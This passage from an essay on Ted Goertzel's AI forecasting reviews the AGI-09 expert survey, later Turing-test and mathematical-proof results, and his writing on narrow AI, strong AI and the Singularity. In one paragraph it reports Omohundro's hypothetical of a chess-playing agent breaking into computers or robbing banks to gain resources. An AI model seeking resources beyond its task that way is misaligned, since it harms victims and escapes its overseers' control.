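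Most respondents thought that enormous funding would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. Some feared that it would attract people who cared more about money and administration than about research, or silence dissenters. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money could not buy. They preferred modest grants to many groups, and several recalled the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, an expensive state programme of the 1980s built around a single approach.

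Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, because the respondents would have been the first to benefit from more money. That is plausible, though people on the edge of a field might reasonably expect the money from a crash programme to go to somebody else. The blogger thought $100 billion excessive for a different reason. He believed that $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years, spread across competing teams, would almost certainly be enough. Answers predicting a small effect from extra funding could therefore mean either that money doesn't help or that a fairly small amount is enough, and the misprint makes them even harder to interpret.

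The respondents agreed most about methods, with a strong majority favouring designs that combined several approaches. The questionnaire listed neural networks, probability theory, logic for uncertain facts, evolutionary learning, hand-coded knowledge and several other techniques. Probability theory had the most supporters of any single technique, but not many.

The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Four put it above 60% in every case. Most of the others thought the risk depended on who built the machine, but they disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Some worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it. The answers varied too much for an average to be of much use.

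### Could anyone have known?

With only 21 respondents, each person accounts for almost five percentage points. Selection bias is a larger problem, because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely travel to a conference on building it. AI Impacts considers the group probably biased towards early dates. Ben Goertzel chaired the conference series and also led OpenCog, an AGI project that combined several techniques. The strong vote for combined designs may therefore reflect the leanings of the conference more than the merits of those designs.

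Armstrong and Sotala published a well-known criticism of all such forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), a year after the journal paper. They studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, and about a third put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which seemed to leave no reason to ask experts.

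This last finding was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, so an expert who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she lists five people who were counted as both, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Ben Goertzel was counted as a non-expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but they support the suspicion that a conference on AGI attracts optimists.

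Sotala (2016) conceded the error in his own post but maintained that experts are still poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They contradict one another, and many of their past predictions have failed. Forecasters also improve mainly by learning quickly whether they were right, which isn't possible with human-level AI. These objections all apply to the AGI-09 survey. Asking for ranges makes respondents reveal their uncertainty, but it doesn't give them the feedback they need to improve.

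Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people can estimate how long steady work will take, but that sudden insights are much harder to date. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. The same difficulty applies to the AGI-09 forecasts, since many respondents said that AGI depended on breakthroughs. Their best guesses for the Turing test centred on 2040, 31 years ahead. That is later than the usual 16 to 25 years, but within the 10 to 50 years that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suspects people choose when they have no real idea.

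Goertzel and his co-authors warned readers to take the answers with "multiple grains of salt" and said that the answers proved nothing about the future. Their main conclusion was that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AI might come soon. To support this, they compared their results with two earlier polls and said that all three broadly agreed.

In 2006, 41% of those polled at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. At most 18% therefore expected it within 50 years. The poll was weak because many participants were probably students and some may have thought the question included consciousness, as AI Impacts explains in *AI@50 Survey*.

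The futurist Bruce Klein got similar results from an online poll in 2007, which received 888 answers. About half of the respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, which describes them only as "friends." Klein was then at Novamente, Ben Goertzel's company, and at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, as Müller and Bostrom note in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. His friends were probably much like the people at AGI-09, so their agreement adds little evidence.

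Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled attendees at the same conference series again in 2011. Nearly half of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. The four pessimists of 2009 were evidently not typical of the field, though respondents who expected a good outcome may still have seen a serious risk of a bad one.

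### The forecasts and what happened

In 2020, the first of the survey's dates, no machine could reliably pass for human. By 2025 one could, at least in short conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released that year, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original arrangement, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its five-minute games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games with the same instructions. Without those instructions, they chose the two models in only 36% and 38% of games, and they chose ELIZA in 23%.

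The respondents who had said that a machine would need to fake human weaknesses were right about how a machine would pass the test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models succeeded because they made mistakes as a person would, and he now regards the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine is. But those games lasted five minutes, the length that the survey's organisers had told people not to imagine. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and models passed those too, though 15 minutes is still well short of an hour.

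If 2025 counts as the date, it falls a quarter of the way from 2020 to 2040. The median respondent's probability rose from 10% to 50% between those years. If it rose evenly, it had reached

10% + (5 ÷ 20) × 40% = 20%

by 2025. The test therefore fell earlier than most of the group expected, though well inside the range they gave. Each further year adds two percentage points, so someone who insists on an hour's conversation would put the pass closer to the middle of the forecast. The figure is rough, because the three dates are medians from 21 different people and not one person's forecast.

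By 2025 models were answering difficult science questions better than people with doctorates, and third-grade schoolwork had stopped being a serious test some time before. Machines reached something like the Nobel milestone in 2026. On 6 October of that year, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard ones. Another showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson judged that either proof alone could have been the result of the year in theoretical computer science. The conjecture's proof came with a version that a computer can check, which was useful because hardly any human had yet understood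 the proof.

These proofs were research of the highest standard, and the forecasts of the seven respondents who expected such work within 20 years now look very good. A strict reader might still wait for a discovery in physics or medicine, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a proof needs no laboratory. The forecast that passing for human would be harder than great science looks weaker, because the model that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators was nowhere near able to write these proofs.

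The respondents were less accurate about how AI would reach these milestones. Large neural networks passed the test and produced the proofs, but few respondents had backed neural networks as a single technique. Companies spent many billions of dollars on the chips and electricity to train and run these networks. In the survey's defense, today's systems also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, along with search and outside tools. But most of these are additions to one very large network, far from the equal mix of methods that the AGI-09 respondents seem to have had in mind.

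The experts' doubts about money were more reasonable. A small team at Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and the greatest spending came after it was clear that larger networks worked better. A hundred billion dollars a year in 2009 might well have gone to the wrong projects, as the experts feared. But they didn't foresee how much money would matter once the right idea arrived.

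None of this proves that the group was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and checking that takes many forecasts. The group's 10% and 90% dates were also 55 years apart, and many careless forecasts would have included 2025 too. The other milestones add less evidence than independent forecasts would, because the same technology brought them all forward.

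The outcome still counts against anyone who was sure that machines would not pass before 2060. The AGI-09 group deserves some credit for taking an early date seriously when most of the AI@50 respondents apparently did not. By Goertzel's standard for statistical models, that credit should stay small until the same kind of people have been right about other things.

Later surveys have reached far more researchers. AI Impacts lists 1,714 responses to a 2023 survey. The combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

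## Later writing on AI and the Singularity

After the 2009 survey, Goertzel turned from asking when human-level AI would arrive to asking how people might build it. His only sole-authored journal paper on AI, *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, appeared in 2014 in a special issue on the risks of AGI. The issue grew out of a December 2012 conference in Oxford that the philosopher Vincent Müller organised with Nick Bostrom. Müller (2014) reports in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. Nine contributions, including a keynote talk, were published.

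Müller notes that almost everyone in AI at the time worked on specialised technology, while a small AGI community wanted to return to the field's original aim of general intelligence. Goertzel thought each side would need the other. He called the two kinds of work "narrow AI" and "strong AI," and by "strong AI" he meant roughly what AGI researchers were trying to build. Philosophers often use "strong AI" for a different idea, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The term "narrow AI" was fairly new. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a paper on AI that learns by acting in the world, credits Ray Kurzweil with introducing it in 2005.

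### Six areas of applied AI

Goertzel again used small-N comparison, the method he had preferred to large statistical models in his work on murder. His six cases were heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. According to the abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, he concluded that the next period of AI would require merging narrow and strong approaches. His reason was that programmers wanted to move beyond narrow tools and build software agents that could act independently in complex environments.

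One way to test this conclusion is to check how often the software in each area encounters situations its designers did not plan for, and whether handling them requires general intelligence.

A device that works independently does not necessarily need general AI. A pacemaker works alone for years with a life at stake, but it hardly ever needs general AI because it responds to very few signals. It detects the heart's own beat and sends a pulse when a beat is late, and many models also have a motion sensor that raises the rate when the patient climbs stairs. Doctors also want the device to be simple enough to test thoroughly.

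Socialist planning is an unusual subject for an AI paper, though a natural one for a sociologist who had once co-written a Marxist textbook. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a method, now called linear programming, for problems of this kind:

maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

so that, for each resource i, aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ

Here xⱼ is the amount of product j to make (never less than zero), cⱼ is the value of one unit of it, aᵢⱼ is how much of resource i that unit uses, and bᵢ is the supply of the resource. Computers can now solve very large versions of this problem. The planners had more trouble finding the right numbers. Soviet managers had good reason to understate what their factories could produce, and a more general AI might catch some who did. But it couldn't settle how much a society should value shoes compared with tanks, because that is a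 political question.

Computer trading gives Goertzel mixed support. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones average fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Some shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, changed hands for one cent. Almost any person would have seen that the price was absurd, so the programs did lack some general ability. Yet regulators found a much simpler remedy than general intelligence by making exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. Narrow programs also have a commercial advantage in trading, since a small program can react in millionths of a second.

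Driving supports Goertzel's argument better, because drivers eventually face unexpected situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best of them covered less than eight miles. By 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. It relied mostly on specialised software, detailed maps and remote staff who could advise the software in unclear situations. More recently Waymo has experimented with a driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini, an approach close to the merger Goertzel described.

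Goertzel paired surveillance with "sousveillance," in which ordinary people record those who have power over them. Face recognition doesn't need general intelligence, but understanding what people are saying and doing used to take human staff, and the number of staff limited how many people a government could watch closely. General language models remove much of that limit. They can also help citizens search public records, but a government can still obtain many records that citizens can't.

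The history of AI in medicine supports both approaches. In the 1970s a Stanford program called MYCIN used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics about as well as specialists did, but doctors never adopted it for routine use. In 2023 GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for medicine, comfortably passed practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. That is good evidence for general methods. But AI's best-known success in biology was AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

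Driving, surveillance and medicine therefore fit Goertzel's conclusion fairly well, planning and trading fit it only in part, and pacemakers do not fit it. The comparison also lacks an advantage of his murder study, in which he and his co-authors knew how each boom had ended. In 2014 strong AI did not exist, so nobody had merged it with narrow AI in any of the six areas. The cases could show where narrow tools fell short, but not that general methods would do better or that a merger was the way to get them.

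### How the forecast turned out

Müller summarises the paper as a forecast that AI would depend increasingly on contributions from strong AI for at least a decade, and more likely for 25 years. Counting from 2014, those periods end in 2024 and 2039. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, published in the same issue, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions, beginning with those made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. According to Müller, they found the predictions poor, especially the optimistic ones. Goertzel's forecast is harder to check than a predicted date for passing the Turing test, because "increasingly dependent" could describe many different futures. A stricter version would have named tasks and a year by which general systems would overtake specialised ones at them.

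Such a forecast would have done well for many tasks. By 2026 general models were translating, writing programs and answering medical questions, all of which had once needed separate systems. But developers built these models by training very large neural networks to predict the next piece of a text, a task that looks extremely narrow, rather than by joining a finished narrow system to a finished strong one. To predict text well across billions of pages, a network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then trained the networks further to follow instructions and solve problems.

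The result is partly the merger Goertzel expected, because a general model now often calls on specialised programs for work they do better. But a general model also often comes closer to replacing them. A company can use one to translate contracts, for example, without a separate translation system. *Embodied Intelligence* instead describes machines that learn by sensing and acting in their surroundings as the most promising path to AGI. Language models became very general without bodies of their own, which counts against the idea that AGI must begin with a body, but robots may still need to learn by sensing and acting.

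Goertzel gave three reasons why the time was right: the exponential growth of computer power over the previous 25 years, the similar growth of data, and a better understanding of "the complex logic of intelligence." The first two were excellent reasons. Neural networks were already improving quickly when the paper came out, and during the 2010s they exceeded expectations in one application after another, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The third looks much weaker, because developers learned to train networks that behave intelligently long before they could explain in any detail how the networks do it.

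People who wanted general AI did contribute a great deal, which supports Goertzel's view. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had earlier worked at Ben Goertzel's company and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence." DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI when most of the field considered it a distraction. Their ambition attracted money and talent, though mostly for neural networks rather than the mixed designs the AGI-09 respondents had favoured.

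Ted Goertzel's forecast bears on AI risk mainly because it gave a reason to expect powerful software agents within a few decades, and so to take seriously the problem Steve Omohundro raised. Omohundro, a computer scientist who gave a keynote at Oxford, worried about agents like those Goertzel expected, which could act independently in complex environments. He argued that even an agent built only to win at chess might break into computers or rob banks, since more resources would help it win, and he wanted mathematical proofs that such systems are safe. Ben Goertzel's paper in the issue proposed a design meant to keep a machine's benevolent goals intact while it improves itself. Müller discusses both ideas as proposals for safer AI, but groups Ted Goertzel's paper with that of Armstrong and colleagues as work on prediction.

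Few people seem to have read Goertzel's paper. By June 2015 the journal's website had recorded 194 views of it and 17,559 of Omohundro's, according to the issue's contents page, *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

### Sceptics and dates

In May 2013, between the Oxford conference and the paper, Goertzel criticised people who doubted the Singularity in a five-star Amazon review of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection in which critics reply to most of the essays. The *Singularity Hypotheses* blog reproduced the review. He thought many of the book's sceptics "demolish straw men" by arguing that nobody can prove a Singularity is coming, when none of the contributors had claimed otherwise. He even called the sceptics more "fideistic," or reliant on faith, than the scientists who were trying to estimate how likely it was.

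Goertzel was right that certainty is the wrong standard, because people reasonably prepare for many things that nobody can prove will happen. But a sceptic could have used Goertzel's own 2002 argument against him. He had refused to trust models of crime that had never predicted anything, and in 2013 theories of the Singularity had no record of successful prediction either. Withholding belief from an untested theory doesn't require faith, though declaring a Singularity impossible might.

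He found the sceptics most convincing on timing, but thought their criticism applied more to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) than to the essays in the new book. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and put the Singularity at around 2045. The later date rests largely on extrapolating from hardware, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spent $10¹² a year on computing, one year's spending would buy

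(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second,

which was about his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 alone to buy that much, so the same yearly spending would buy a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

The arithmetic is simple, but it doesn't show whether anyone will know how to turn the computing power into intelligence. Müller criticised Kurzweil for equating the two. Later events have given Kurzweil more support, because cheap computing proved very important and machines passed short Turing tests in 2025, four years before his date. His public bet on the subject with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, and he has not yet won it. The review gives no date for the Singularity. Goertzel praised the essays for admitting what their writers didn't know while having "the courage to make the most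 of what we do."

### *The End of the Beginning*

Müller wrote in his editorial that none of the issue's contributors described the future of AI as a "singularity," and that the word was by then largely discredited among academics. Goertzel still used it in the subtitle of his next project, *The End of the Beginning*, a collection he edited with his son Ben (Goertzel and Goertzel, 2015). Its publisher, Humanity+ Press, belongs to a futurist organisation of which Ben was then vice chairman.

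The editors, Ted and Ben Goertzel, asked their contributors about how society and the economy would change in the years before a Singularity, more than about a world that already had fully mature technology. In their call for chapters, they asked whether the few would keep advanced technologies for themselves, whether automation would cause mass unemployment and who would then support the unemployed, and whether surveillance would serve an all-seeing state or let everyone watch everyone. This is the fullest list of social concerns about AI that Ted Goertzel signed, though he and Ben recommended no policies on them in the call. They also wrote that whether human life would persist in anything like its present form was "an open question."

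The call also warned contributors that existing theories in sociology and economics were based on past patterns. If the Singularity hypothesis was even roughly correct, the future would be very different, and such theories could offer "insight and inspiration" but not reliable guidance. It is striking that a sociologist signed this statement. Its reasoning also makes forecasts harder to criticise, because forecasters can answer an appeal to history by saying that history no longer applies.

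The two Goertzels wrote the opening chapter, *Predicting the Age of Post-Human Intelligences*. In their earlier call, they wrote that nobody knew when a Singularity would come, or whether it would, and that people would live with the possibility for the next few decades. They expected elements of human-level or superhuman AI to emerge "gradually and unevenly over a period of years," without one dramatic event. This has been a good description so far, because machines could hold a conversation and prove theorems well before they could do most physical work.

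Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote the second chapter, has long trusted the past more than the editors advise. In earlier work he estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He reasoned that after another change of that size, the economy might double in weeks or months. His argument uses history to predict something unprecedented, but it rests on only two earlier transitions, a very small sample even by Goertzel's standards.

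The book has 21 chapters, listed in Heylighen (2015), *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, and its contributors held very different views. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, wrote *How Will the Artilect War Start?* "Artilect" is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. He has argued for years that humanity will split over whether to build such machines, and that the two sides will fight a war that could kill billions. Francis Heylighen, a researcher on complex systems, wrote *Return to Eden?* He expects superintelligence to emerge from people and machines connected through the internet, in a "global brain" that could solve most human problems, though he sees serious dangers on the way. The war de Garis predicts depends on people facing a clear choice about whether to build the machines, and they might never face one if development is gradual, as the editors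 expected.

The contributors also had different plans for money. Chris Odom described a decentralised system for financial and legal transactions. Ben Goertzel proposed replacing money for many purposes with software that matches what people offer with what they want. Barter usually fails because two people seldom each want what the other has, but a computer can find long chains of exchange in which everyone gets something. The software would still have to choose the best of the possible chains, which raises a small version of the planners' problem with values.

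Ben Goertzel also wrote chapters on human nature and on a human-friendly world after the Singularity, and one with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj on sousveillance. The only chapter Ted wrote alone is *Capitalism, Socialism, Singularitarianism*. Its title plays on *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), in which the economist Joseph Schumpeter predicted that capitalism's own success would undermine it and lead to socialism. After many years away from Marxism, Ted was again writing about what might come after capitalism.

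Father and son ended the book with *Looking Backward from 2100*, which they wrote together. The title recalls Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), whose hero falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find Boston under a form of socialism. Max More, a philosopher and futurist, likewise wrote his chapter as a report from 2040. Such scenarios can draw attention to consequences that readers might miss if given only a date. They can also make a future seem likelier than it is, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.
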